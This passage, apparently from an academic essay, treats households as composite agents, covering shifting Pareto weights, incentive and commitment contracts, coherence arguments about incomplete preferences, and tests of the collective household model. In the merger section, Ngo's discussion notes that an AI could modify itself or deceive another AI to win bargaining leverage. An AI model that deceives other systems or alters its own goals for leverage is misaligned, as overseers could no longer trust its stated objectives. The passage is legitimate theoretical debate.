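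The bad year shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the mother promises him one more unit of utility after bad years. If he works hard, a bad year comes with probability 0.2, so the promise helps to keep him in the house, which is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her. But bad years come with probability 0.5 if he slacks, so the promise also makes hard work less attractive relative to slacking, which lowers her payoff by (0.5 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.3. The net benefit is 0.1, and she has to keep the promise with probability 0.2, so the weight is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

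With these weights she pays him 5.64 after a good year and 0.25 after a bad one. The higher pay gives him 3.75 more units of utility, and hard work raises his chance of a good year by 0.3, so he is just willing to work hard if the effort lowers his utility by 1.125. His weight averages 0.8 × 2.375 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2, which is λ. The average always equals λ because the probabilities of all the results add up to one whether he works or not. His pay averages 4.56, although a steady 4 would give him the same expected utility. The mother pays the extra 0.56 because she can't watch him.

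The ratio in the formula measures how strongly a result suggests that he slacked. Holmstrom calls this paradoxical, because the contract makes hard work worth his while, so the mother already knows that he worked and that a bad year was bad luck. She still pays him only 0.25, because otherwise he would have had no reason to work.

His weight therefore depends on evidence about his effort, and the shop's takings matter only as part of that evidence. Holmstrom proved that the parties can use any additional information about effort, however imperfect, to make both of them better off. If customers complain more often when the husband slacks, the mother should pay him less after complaints, even if the shop took in as much as usual. A neighbour who records only the takings and each person's share would see the household divide the same sum in two different ways.

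Effort can also vary continuously. In Holmstrom's example, a machine's expected running time depends on a repairman's effort. When λ is 1/2, the repairman's weight is 1/4 plus half the machine's actual running time, and he puts in half the effort he would if someone were watching. Some problems of this kind have no best contract. If the result is effort plus normally distributed noise, for example, the formula gives a negative weight for very bad results, and no level of pay corresponds to a negative weight. The employer can get ever closer to the outcome with full observation by punishing rarer results more harshly, but can never reach it.

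### Bad luck that lasts

Now suppose the husband runs the shop for two years, hard work costs him 1.125 each year, and neither he nor the mother discounts the future. Let λ be 3, since at 2 he would need a negative weight after two bad years. His weights under the best contract are:

| | First year | Second year, if good | Second year, if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year good | 3.19 | 3.56 | 1.69 |
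| First year bad | 2.25 | 2.63 | 0.75 |

A bad first year lowers his weight by 0.75, and the reduction carries over into the second year. If the mother had to punish him within one year, she would have to lower it by 1.5. Because he dislikes large swings in pay, spreading the penalty over two years costs her less. His second-year pay therefore depends partly on how the first year went. After a good second year, he earns 12.69 if the first year was good and 6.89 if it was bad.

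Each first-year weight is the average of the two weights that can follow it. For example, 0.8 × 2.63 + 0.2 × 0.75 is 2.25. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale, and William Rogerson showed in 1985 that the inverse of marginal utility is one in contracts of this kind. This holds because the mother can always take a little utility from the husband this year and return the same amount next year, whatever next year's result, without changing his incentives in either year. Each unit of utility she shifts saves her 1/*u*′ this year and costs her the average of 1/*u*′ next year. If the two amounts differed, she could gain by shifting utility between the years, so under the best contract they are equal.

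Hopenhayn and Jarque find the same property when the hidden choice happens only once. In their model, a worker's productivity is fixed at birth or by an unobserved action at the start, and its effects persist. The worker's consumption in any period depends on how strongly the whole output history indicates high productivity.

### The drift towards nothing

A martingale has a steady average, but a typical path need not stay near it. This can happen to the son's weight when his needs vary from year to year and only he can observe them. When he says his needs are high, the mother gives him more this year but promises him less in future, so that he doesn't say so every year. When he says they are low, she promises him more. His weight is what one more unit of promised utility would cost her, and Golosov and colleagues show that this cost is a martingale too.

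With logarithmic utility, each report multiplies the son's weight by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 when he reports low needs and 0.5 when he reports high needs, and the two are equally likely. The average factor is 1, so his expected weight never changes. But after ten years of each, in any order, his weight is about 6% of its starting value. The average stays constant only because a few very lucky sons would end up with enormous weights. Twenty low reports in a row, which have about one chance in a million, would multiply the weight by more than 3,000.

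Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall proved in 1990 that in the long run this drift leaves the person with nothing. Golosov and colleagues give the proof for people whose needs are private. The weight is a martingale that cannot fall below zero, and by a theorem of probability such a quantity converges on almost every path. It cannot converge to a positive value, because reports of high needs keep coming and each one lowers it. So it converges to zero, and the person's consumption does too.

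This result, called immiseration, rests on several assumptions.

- The relationship never ends, and both sides are bound to it for ever.
- Needs in one year reveal nothing about needs in the next.
- The planner can move resources between years at an interest rate that matches people's impatience.
- Nothing limits how little the planner may promise.
- The first bit of consumption is worth so much that marginal utility is infinite at zero.

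If utility also has no lower limit, a person's promised utility falls without bound with probability 1. If utility has a lower limit, the only stable distribution of promised utility puts everyone at that limit.

The result holds without some of these assumptions. Andrew Atkeson and Robert Lucas (1992) found the same growing inequality in a society that cannot save from one period to the next. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025) let the agent's private type persist instead of assuming that needs are independent from year to year, and the best contract still drives consumption and utility down without bound. In their numerical work, persistence speeds up this decline.

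*Insuring uninsurable income* (2022) proposes a contract that avoids the drift by moving each private shock into the next period's promise, while keeping honesty worthwhile. With a suitable initial promise, people who sign it are better off than they would be on their own. This does not make it the best contract available, so it does not contradict the theorem. An arbiter can therefore keep components honest without ruining them, but a self-interested arbiter may have no reason to choose this contract.

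A lower limit on promised utility changes the outcome. Golosov and colleagues require the planner to keep promised utility between two limits. People who reach the lower one move back up, and the distribution of fortunes across the population becomes stable. In a household, the son's freedom to leave can set that lower limit.

### Threats to leave

Suppose now that the mother knows everything about the son, the household has 100 a year to divide, and both have logarithmic utility. His weight is then the ratio of his share to hers. He will stay for 20 a year, which makes his weight 1/4, until an employer in town offers him a job. The job is permanent if he takes it, but the offer lapses if he doesn't accept within the year. He values all later years together as much as the present one, and he never expects another offer.

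| Year | Job offer, in yearly value | Son's weight | Son's share | Son's share if nobody trusts the mother's promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/4 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 2/3 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | none | 2/3 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 2/3 | 40 | 45 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 50 | he leaves |

The weight stays the same until the son would rather leave, then rises just enough to keep him, and does not fall when the offer lapses. Thomas and Worrall (1988) found this rule in wage contracts that either side can abandon, and Kocherlakota (1996) found it for people who share risks without being able to bind each other. When both sides can leave, the weight can also fall, but only enough to keep the other party.

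The last column shows why the mother doesn't plan to cut his share again. If he expected to go back to 20 after year 2, she would have to give him 80 that year to match a lifetime at 40. Promising him 40 a year for good keeps him just as well and costs her less, because extra money is worth more to either of them when they have less of it. In year 5 the one-year payment would have to be 125, which is more than the household has.

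In years 1 and 3, the household has 100 to divide and the son has no offer. It gives him 20 in year 1 and 40 in year 3, although he would accept either amount rather than move out. As with the workshop, the neighbour can't remove this violation of WARP by counting only the options that the son would accept. To predict the division, the neighbour has to know about an offer that no longer exists. Economists have used data on couples to look for this kind of lasting shift.

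A component who expects good offers starts with a smaller share. In the pie example from Cole and Kubler, the principal and the agent both have logarithmic utility. The agent requires a contract worth as much to him as a fifth of the pie in every period. Each period, he has an even chance of an outside opportunity worth as much to him as two thirds of the pie for ever. When the first such opportunity arrives, his weight rises to 2 and he gets two thirds of the pie from then on. Until then he gets less than a fifth, because he knows a large raise is coming. If each period counts half as much as the one before it, he starts with 1.8 per cent of the pie.

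### Where the past is kept

Economists usually solve problems that run over many periods with a Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the highest attainable sum of today's payoff and the discounted value of tomorrow's situation. This works because a single decision maker who arrives at tomorrow's situation doesn't need to consider the past. The mother does need to consider it, because in year 3 she owes her son something, even though the money available and his present offer are the same as in year 1.

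Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, show that in such problems the solution does not satisfy the Bellman equation, and they repair it by adding the debt to the description of the situation. They sum up past commitments in a state variable made from past multipliers, and this variable supplies the weights for the rest of the problem. In the household's case, the repaired equation is

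*F*(*w*, *z*) = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over *x* of {*u*₀(*x*) + *w u*₁(*x*) + λ(*u*₁(*x*) − *R*(*z*)) + β E[*F*(*w* + λ, *z*′)]}.

The son enters the year with weight *w*. This year's circumstances, including any offer, are *z*, and next year's are *z*′. *R*(*z*) is the lifetime value to him of leaving, and β is the discount factor. If he would stay anyway, λ is 0 and his weight carries over unchanged. If the constraint binds, λ is positive and he carries the weight *w* + λ into every later year. In year 2 of the table, λ is 5/12, which raises his weight from 1/4 to 2/3.

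The husband's weights accumulate in the same way, except that each incentive multiplier is first multiplied by a measure of what the result suggests about his effort. This measure can be negative, so an incentive multiplier can lower his weight, whereas a participation multiplier can only raise a component's weight. After two good years his weight is 3.56, which is the original 3 plus 0.19 from the first year and 0.37 from the second.

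The weight is a complete record of the debt only if each weight corresponds to one promise. Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, study what happens when several solutions tie. In a one-person problem, a careless choice among the tied solutions can produce inconsistent multipliers, but the decisions are still optimal. In a contract with several parties, it can produce contradictory promises and suboptimal outcomes. This can happen when money is worth the same to everyone, because a weight of 1 then fits every division of it. The remedy is to record the promise along with the weight and require each year's choice to agree with that promise.

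### Disagreement about the odds

A component's weight can also move when nobody wants to leave or hides anything. Suppose the son puts the probability of a dry summer at 0.9 and the mother puts it at 0.3. The weather doesn't affect their income of 100, and they start with equal weights.

Before the summer, an efficient plan maximizes the sum of her expected utility by her probabilities and his expected utility by his. We can split this sum into one part for a dry summer and one for a wet summer. Whatever they do in a dry summer affects only the dry part, so the plan has to maximize that part by itself:

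*w*₀*P*₀(dry) E₀[*u*₀ | dry] + *w*₁*P*₁(dry) E₁[*u*₁ | dry].

*P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities that the mother and son assigned in advance, and E₀ and E₁ are their expectations. Each person's utility is now weighted by its original weight times the probability they gave to what happened. The son's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the mother's 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Scaled to add up to one, these are 0.75 and 0.25. If the summer is wet instead, the scaled weights are 0.125 for the son and 0.875 for the mother.

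Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived this rule for a machine that acts for several people over many steps. It uses the arithmetic of Bayes' rule to update how much each person counts. With logarithmic utility, the son gets 75 after a dry summer and 12.5 after a wet one. Both prefer this to an even split, because each expects to be right. The son expects his weight to rise from 0.5 to about 0.69 by his own probabilities, and the mother expects the same for her weight by hers. If they agreed about the odds, both weights would be multiplied by the same number, so their ratio would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

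A selfish arbiter has the same reason to follow the rule as a fair one. The son's participation constraint depends on what he expects to get, so she can satisfy it most cheaply by promising him money in the events that he considers likely and she doesn't.

Critch and Russell illustrate the disadvantage of fixed weights with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects a utility of 27. If it instead maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake, the outcome depends on Alice's share of the weight. Between one third and two thirds, the robot splits every cake and each person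 gets 20. Below that range Bob gets every cake, and above it Alice does. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the choices tie, but one person still expects less than 27.

The robot's plan as a whole is coherent in an unusual sense. Critch and Russell prove that it is the best plan for a single decision maker who thinks a coin toss has settled which of two worlds is real. In one, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, and in the other the same holds for Bob. But an observer who assumed the robot had ordinary beliefs about cakes could explain its choices only with a utility function that favors Alice eating red cake and Bob eating green cake, which neither of them wants for its own sake.

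The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, and still hold different ones, when they agree on the plan. It also requires them to honour the agreement after the colour is known, when one of them has lost the bet.

### The arbiter's own temptation

All three kinds of contract leave the mother with something to gain by breaking her word. Once the husband has worked, rewarding him no longer affects his effort. Once the son's offer has lapsed, she could cut his share from 40 back to 20 and he would have no better option. After a dry summer, she would rather go back to equal weights.

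Sometimes both sides would like to change the contract. After the husband has worked but before anyone knows the result, his risky pay has an expected utility of 4 to him and costs the mother 4.56 on average. Both would prefer a guaranteed 4.2. But if he expected the mother to replace the risky pay every time, he would not work. She faced the same problem when she and the son could both gain by replacing the workshop deal he had already accepted.

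An arbiter bound by her promises therefore makes choices that depend on the past. If she isn't bound, she sets the weights afresh each year, and her household looks more consistent to the neighbour. In the last column of the table, the son gets the same share in years 1 and 3, and anyone who knows the current offer can work out his share. But the household is worse off without binding promises, because the mother has to give him 80 to keep him in year 2 and loses him in year 5.

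Suppose no court will enforce her promises, so that she keeps them only when it pays her to. If she breaks one, she can give the son 20 for a year before he moves out, and living alone is then worth 40 a year to her. Like him, she counts all later years together as much as the present one. If she has promised him *c* a year, she will keep her promise only if

2 ln(100 − *c*) ≥ ln 80 + ln 40.

This is an incentive constraint on the arbiter. It holds if *c* is at most about 43.4, so the son can trust a promise of 40 but not one of 50. To match the offer of 50 in year 5, his mother has to pay him about 57.6 that year, before he turns the job down, and 43.4 every year after that. His weight rises to 1.36. It then falls to 0.77 because he cannot trust her to keep a larger promise, although his tastes have not changed and no new offer has come.

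The same limit applies to bets. After a dry summer she owes the son 75, which would leave her with 25 for the year. Even if she could count on 50 in every later year, she would do better to break the agreement. A son who knows this will not accept the bet, so their weights can move only as far as she is willing to let them.

The arbiter's temptation to depart from her plan also complicates the analysis of honesty, because the revelation principle assumes that she keeps to it. If the mother will use what the son tells her to drive a harder bargain later, he may not want to tell her everything now, even if the contract would make honesty worthwhile as long as she kept to it.

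In *Political Economy of Mechanisms* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Mikhail Golosov and Aleh Tsyvinski study an arbiter of this kind on the scale of a country. A self-interested ruler collects what people produce and is supposed to return most of it under an agreed scheme. He can keep it instead, and the citizens can only respond by replacing him. To deter him, they have to let him expect enough rent from staying in office to outweigh what he could take at once. This constraint distorts how much people work and save. The distortions disappear in the long run if the ruler is at least as patient as the citizens, because the prospect of future rents is then enough to deter him, but they remain if he is less patient.

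## Whether incoherence costs the arbiter enough to be repaired

A household that contradicts itself can lose money. When the son insisted on half the best he could get, the household picked *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. Suppose it has *a*, and a dealer offers to swap it for *c*. The son now insists on at least 2, and *a* gives him only 1, so the household swaps. He pays the dealer a small fee and is still far better off. The dealer then offers to swap *c* for *b*, and then *b* for *a*. Both swaps suit the mother, so she pays a fee for each. The household now has *a* again and has paid three fees. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

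Some theorists of agency infer that incoherence cannot last in anything that has resources to lose, because someone will notice the losses and the composite will reorganize until one utility function describes it. This inference assumes that every kind of incoherence causes losses and that whoever bears the losses can stop them. Researchers in agent foundations have argued more about the losses than about who bears them.

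### Committees that refuse to trade

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that an agent can have incoherent preferences without losing money. A money pump requires circular preferences, but a committee in which every member has a veto can have gaps in its preferences without any circle. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. Whichever topping they have, the member who prefers it vetoes a swap, so no dealer can make money from them. The committee is not indifferent between the toppings, since an indifferent committee would accept a swap in either direction. Wentworth also argued that, over finitely many options, any preferences without a circle match those of some committee that acts only when all its members agree.

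Gaps also appear when choices depend on the past. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can remove the contradiction by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. Nobody can move between these states, so the person has no preference between them. A financial market can accept a trade on one occasion and refuse it on another at the same prices, because its hidden state, the distribution of wealth among the traders, has changed. Similarly, the household divided 100 differently before and after the son turned down a job.

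### The pizza contract

Wentworth later changed his mind after Nate Soares persuaded him that he had left out contracts. In one of their examples, two traders face two offers. The first takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses it. The second takes two mushrooms from Bob and gives Alice three peppers, so Bob refuses it. If they agree to accept both offers and Alice gives Bob one pepper, each gains a pepper.

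In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell give an example without side payments. John and David share a pizza and have these utilities.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their pizza, and they accept only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices. If refusing to switch between two toppings in either direction meant a tie, mushroom would tie with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni. Mushroom would then tie with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

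Before any offers arrive, each man can agree to give up his veto, either for certain or with some probability, settled by a random draw after they sign. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table shows the chance, in 64ths, of ending with each topping.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
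| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 |
| Only John gives his up | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| Both give theirs up | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 |

John would not give up his veto alone, because he would get more anchovy and less mushroom and pepperoni, both of which he prefers. In the last row, anchovy is as likely as it was under the vetoes, but 3/64 of the probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each man's expected utility by 3/64. Once the draw has decided whether David keeps his veto, one utility function fits their choices. If he has given it up, pepperoni ranks above anchovy, and if he has kept it, the two can rank equally above mushroom.

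Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever a group prefers one option to another and has no preference between either and a third. Without such a trio, the group's preferences already fit a utility function. Missing preferences that prevent this fit would therefore be unstable, because the members gain by filling them in.

The contract improves only the men's overall odds. Whatever the offers, it never leaves them with a topping that both prefer to the one they would have had under their vetoes. If the offers are mushroom, anchovy and mushroom, for example, they end with anchovy instead of mushroom, so David gains and John loses. Better odds are enough for the men because each maximizes expected utility, but it is less clear that a single chooser with gaps in its preferences has to care about the odds. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance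 for Incomplete Preferences* that it does, and that it should prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same chances of outcomes it prefers. They reject the rival principle that a gamble is acceptable if it is certain not to end in an outcome one likes less.

Wentworth and Lorell list weaknesses in their own argument. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell call "inconsistently myopic".

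### Whether every gap costs something

Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that people can reliably shut down relies on gaps in the systems' preferences. He replied that only one rule had been shown to lose, the one by which John and David refuse any topping that either of them likes less than the present one. Under a rule Thornley calls Caprice, they would compare whole sequences of trades and rule out a sequence if another is at least as good for both men and better for at least one. Suppose they have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Making both swaps beats keeping the mushroom, so they make at least the first. They may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and they still have no preference between the two.

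If John and David cannot foresee the second swap, they may miss out on the pepperoni. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. They don't know what they have missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. Wentworth answered that people often know how likely an offer is without knowing whether it will come, as John and David do.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain if it plans ahead and follows a particular rule. Under this rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any of them that none of the others beat at an earlier point. The proof covers known risks and, if the agent reasons backwards from the end, risks that depend on what it plans to do later.

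When the agent discovers options it had never thought of, the rule can force it to choose one way where it had no preference before. Petersen shows that this effect is limited. If the options fall into groups that cannot be compared with one another, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. The proof assumes no chance events.

Wentworth objected that an agent like this picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that a choice doesn't reveal a strict preference if the agent might choose differently next time. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that option.

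If the members of a composite agent can randomize among plans, and they choose a plan that no other plan improves on for every member, an observer can find Pareto weights that fit it. The plan then looks like the choice of a single maximizer. The observer can tell that the members have not fixed their weights only if they later settle on a plan that needs different ones. Petersen's result shows that they can leave the weights open without incurring a sure loss.

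### Who pays for the household's mistakes

Neither John and David nor Petersen's agents have an arbiter. The argument below is a deduction from the model of the household, not a published finding.

To make book against someone is to sell them bets on which they are sure to lose. Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, applied the idea to people whose preferences violate independence. The mother can be exploited this way when she would rather toss a coin between the two applications than make either. The toss was worth 0.575 to her, and applying for *q* was worth 0.55. Suppose a dealer runs the toss for a fee that costs her 0.02, and the son takes each toss at face value but can leave once the coin has landed. A fresh toss is worth 0.555 to her after the fee, so she prefers it to applying for *q*. She therefore pays for another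 toss if the coin lands on *q*, and also if it lands on *p*, because the son then won't go along with applying for *p*. If she gives up after three tosses and applies for *q*, she ends with 0.49, although she could have had 0.55 at the start.

The son loses nothing, because each toss offers him exactly his reservation utility and he would leave if he had to pay any of the fee. His mother therefore pays all of it. Likewise, whenever every component gets exactly his reservation utility, only the arbiter can lose, so she has good reason to prevent the loss.

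Stopping the loss need not make the household coherent. She could avoid paying the dealer by applying for *q* at once, but she does better if she and the son bind themselves to the first toss, because even after one fee she expects 0.555. This ends the pump, but the household still prefers a coin toss to either of the options the toss decides between, which no expected-utility maximizer does.

A loss can fall on a component who has a rent. In the workshop example with equal odds, the mother expected to earn 2.5, and a son of the high type had a rent of 1. Suppose an investigator offers to tell the mother her son's type for 0.7. She could then build the right size and charge him its full value.

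| Son's type | Mother before | Son before | Mother after the fee | Son after | Change in their total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.5 | 1 | 3.8 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Low | 1.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

Her average rises from 2.5 to 2.55, so she hires the investigator. Together she and her son are poorer whichever type he is, and they have paid for a fact he already knew. If the son's tastes changed every year, the investigator could sell the household the same service every year. A single agent would count this as waste, but the arbiter has no reason to end it, because on average the son loses more than the household does, which leaves her better off.

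The arbiter also prefers to keep some losses that she bears herself. The household passed up a gain when it stayed put because the son would have lost 40 by moving, but offering him enough from the start would have halved her expected earnings. The argument that losses force a composite to become coherent therefore holds for an arbiter only when she bears the loss herself and would lose less by repairing the incoherence. Paying to shrink a menu can meet these conditions, since it raises her own utility.

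### Merging into one maximizer

Critics told Ngo that a coalition would maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. One of them had in mind two AI systems that merge by building a single agent to maximize that sum. The frontier is the set of results that no other merger improves for both systems. If the result they agree on lies on a straight stretch of the frontier, they would first toss a coin to decide which maximizer to become.

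Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, their actions will sometimes clash, and the couple will fall short of the frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's utility into account. But the dictator would have no incentive to keep doing so once in power, so each spouse will prefer to keep some control and accept the inefficiency. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

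Another participant proposed that the two agents could make the promise credible by jointly building a successor, checking its code, and handing over everything they own to it. Ngo objected that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network doesn't have. Even then, an agent could gain by changing itself beforehand. For example, an agent that claimed to get very angry without cake could make itself really get that angry, which would strengthen its claim in the bargaining. The reply was that a superintelligent system could probably work out another's original goals from its history. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent system can put just as much effort into deceiving it.

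In a later exchange, a critic argued that any coalition of equals is unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and become one expected-utility maximizer. Ngo replied that this is very far from the Pareto frontier. The distance depends on the members' utility functions. If the mother and son have square-root utilities and draw lots for all of 100, each expects a utility of 5, while an even split gives each about 7.1. If their utilities equaled the amounts they received, each would expect 50 either way, so the lottery would be no worse. Ngo conceded that coalitions can collapse into dictatorships, as countries do, but added that countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by those that don't.

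The self-interested arbiter of a household is already its dictator, and Ngo's objection describes her accurately. She counts the son's utility only because he can leave, so she would like to reset his weight once his job offer has lapsed. The critics are right that she will look for arrangements on the frontier, but she is limited to those she can be trusted to keep. To get more than his reservation utility, a component needs some hold over her, such as access to a court or knowledge of a secret.

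### Describing the contradiction away

The choices might also become coherent without any change in behaviour, if outcomes are described in more detail. Soares said that markets look inconsistent only to an observer who records total quantities of goods. If the observer also records who owns what, a market can reasonably treat a gain for Alice differently from the same gain for Bob. Similarly, the mother's choices contradict each other when the neighbour records only houses, towns and shares. If he also records the rents she leaves, the promises she owes and the menu she chose from, he can describe everything she does as maximising one function.

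This defence can make any behaviour coherent if outcomes are described finely enough. The household violated WARP when it picked *a* from {*a*, *b*} and *b* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Suppose the neighbour now records the outcomes as "*a* from a menu of two" and "*b* from a menu that also had *c*". No outcome appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict. He can give a utility of 1 to whatever the household picked and 0 to everything else, and the function fits perfectly. The same method would fit a household that chose by rolling dice, so he learns nothing about the household from this kind of coherence.

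A useful description must allow the choices to fail the test. One way to ensure this is to fix the description before looking at the choices and to add only what the parties' constraints depend on. The son's claim depends on only one fact about the menu, the best he could have had. If the neighbour records each option with that number, the menus {*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} belong together because the number is 4 in all of them. The household's choices from these menus fit one ranking, with *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. They would not have fit if, for instance, the household had picked *c* from {*b*, *c*} and *b* from all three.

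Promises can pass the same kind of test. In the job-offer example, the neighbour can record the son's weight at the start of each year. The rule then predicts that an offer of 30 will leave his share at 40, because he already has more. If his share changed, the description would be wrong.

A stricter restriction would separate two outcomes only if at least one party's utility differs between them. A house the household was sure to get would then be the same outcome as that house won in a gamble, because the mother and the son each get the same utility in both cases. The household's choices between *p* and *q* would still violate independence. The son's claim on a menu would count as part of the outcome only if *b* was worth less to him when *c* had been available, because he resented being denied *c*. If he was only bargaining hard, the household's choices would still violate WARP.

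The arbiter often comes out coherent under the looser restriction, and the household often comes out incoherent under the stricter one. The household loses the same amount of money either way. The investigator who sells the mother her son's secret collects 0.7 however the neighbour describes the outcomes.

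## What choice data from households show

Economists usually study households through surveys of what each one bought, at what prices and on what income, and sometimes of who earned the money. These surveys rarely record the household's promises, its members' private tastes or the offers they turned down. Economists have tested households with this kind of data more often than any other composite agent, and much of this work starts from what happens when a price changes.

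### Dearer tools and dearer books

Suppose the mother and son have 100 to spend on food, books and tools, each costing 1 a unit. She spends half her money on food and half on books, and he spends half of his on food and half on tools. The son could earn 40 at a job in town, where prices are the same. The wage keeps pace with the price of food. To keep him, the mother gives him 40, which leaves 60 for her.

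Now the price of tools rises by 1 per cent, and the household receives an extra 0.2, just enough to buy its old basket. Economists study compensated changes like this to exclude the effect of being poorer. The job in town still pays 40, so the son still gets 40. The mother keeps the 0.2 and spends half of it on books. If the price of books rises by 1 per cent instead, the household needs an extra 0.3, which also goes to the mother. The son then buys as many tools as before, even though a higher price of tools increased purchases of books.

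The Slutsky matrix lists how much purchases of each good change per unit change in each price, for small compensated price changes. For anyone who maximizes one utility function, the matrix is symmetric, so the effect of the price of tools on purchases of books equals the effect of the price of books on purchases of tools. This household's matrix is not symmetric, so its purchases cannot be those of a single consumer maximizing one utility function.

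| | Price of food | Price of books | Price of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food bought | −25 | 15 | 10 |
| Books bought | 5 | −15 | 10 |
| Tools bought | 20 | 0 | −20 |

Prices cause the departure from symmetry by changing one number, the division of money between mother and son. When the price of tools rises, purchasing power shifts from him to her at a rate of 20 per unit of price. Each unit shifted adds half a book and takes away half a tool, so the whole departure for that price is 10 more books and 10 fewer tools per unit of price. The other prices work the same way, and only the rate of the shift differs. Every row of the departure is therefore a multiple of one row, which means the departure has rank one. In a household of three adults, two divisions can move, so the departure can have rank two.

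A changing Pareto weight does not always make the matrix asymmetric. Suppose that leaving gives the son the same utility at all prices. When the price of tools rises, the mother now has to give him the whole 0.2 to keep him as well off as before, so she buys no additional books and the two effects are equal again. For each basket, there is a maximum utility the mother can get by sharing it while keeping the son at his reservation utility. This maximum is a utility function over baskets, and she buys the basket that maximizes it. Her household therefore passes the test for a single consumer, even though the son's Pareto weight falls as income rises. In this model, the matrix is asymmetric only when the son's reservation utility depends on prices or on the household's income.

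### Couples and people living alone

Browning and Chiappori (1998) derived the general result in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*. Their only assumption about how household members settle their differences is that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for all of them. Economists call this the collective model, as opposed to the unitary model, in which the household has one utility function. In the collective model, a couple's matrix must be the sum of a symmetric matrix and a rank-one matrix, and the symmetric part must have the signs it would have for a single consumer.

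Browning and Chiappori (1998) tested the theory on Canadian surveys of household spending, comparing couples with people who lived alone. The people living alone passed the test for symmetry. The couples failed it but passed the weaker test, which allows a rank-one departure from symmetry. The comparison helps rule out the wrong demand formula or badly measured prices as the reason the couples failed, because those faults should affect single people as well.

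The weaker test needs data on more goods. It subtracts the matrix's transpose, in which rows and columns are swapped, from the matrix itself. For a single consumer the difference is zero, and for a couple its rank is at most two. The difference always has an even rank, and because spending has to match the budget, its rank with *n* goods is at most *n* − 1. With three or four goods the rank cannot exceed two, so every household passes. A couple can fail this part of the test only if there are at least five goods, and a household of three adults only if there are at least seven. Many surveys record dozens of goods, but economists usually combine them into a few groups because prices within a group move together.

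The collective model assumes only that households are efficient, and some are not. In a French survey, economists could reject the unitary model but not efficiency. In rural Burkina Faso, Christopher Udry found that households used less of each input on women's plots than on men's, other things equal. Moving some inputs to the women's plots should have raised the total harvest. A household whose members cannot trust each other with the proceeds might leave the inputs where they are, much as the mother kept the household in the more expensive town. But spouses who farm separately and do not cooperate would do the same, so inefficiency alone is not evidence of an arbiter.

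### Who receives the money

If a household acts as one consumer, its choices do not depend on which member receives a given sum, a property economists call income pooling. They cannot test it simply by comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less, because earnings depend on how much each spouse chooses to work, and couples who choose differently may also have different tastes.

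*Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) uses a change in British policy as a cleaner test of income pooling. In the late 1970s the government moved a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives, which changed who received the money much more than how much a family had. If families pooled their income, they should have kept buying much the same things. Instead, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's.

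Other things changed in Britain in those years, including the prices of clothes. Economists later used records of individual households to examine a wider range of goods and found that mothers and children gained at fathers' expense. They found no similar shift among married couples without children, who did not receive the benefit. Parents might also feel obliged to spend a payment called child benefit on children, which could explain the spending on children's clothes but not why mothers gained.

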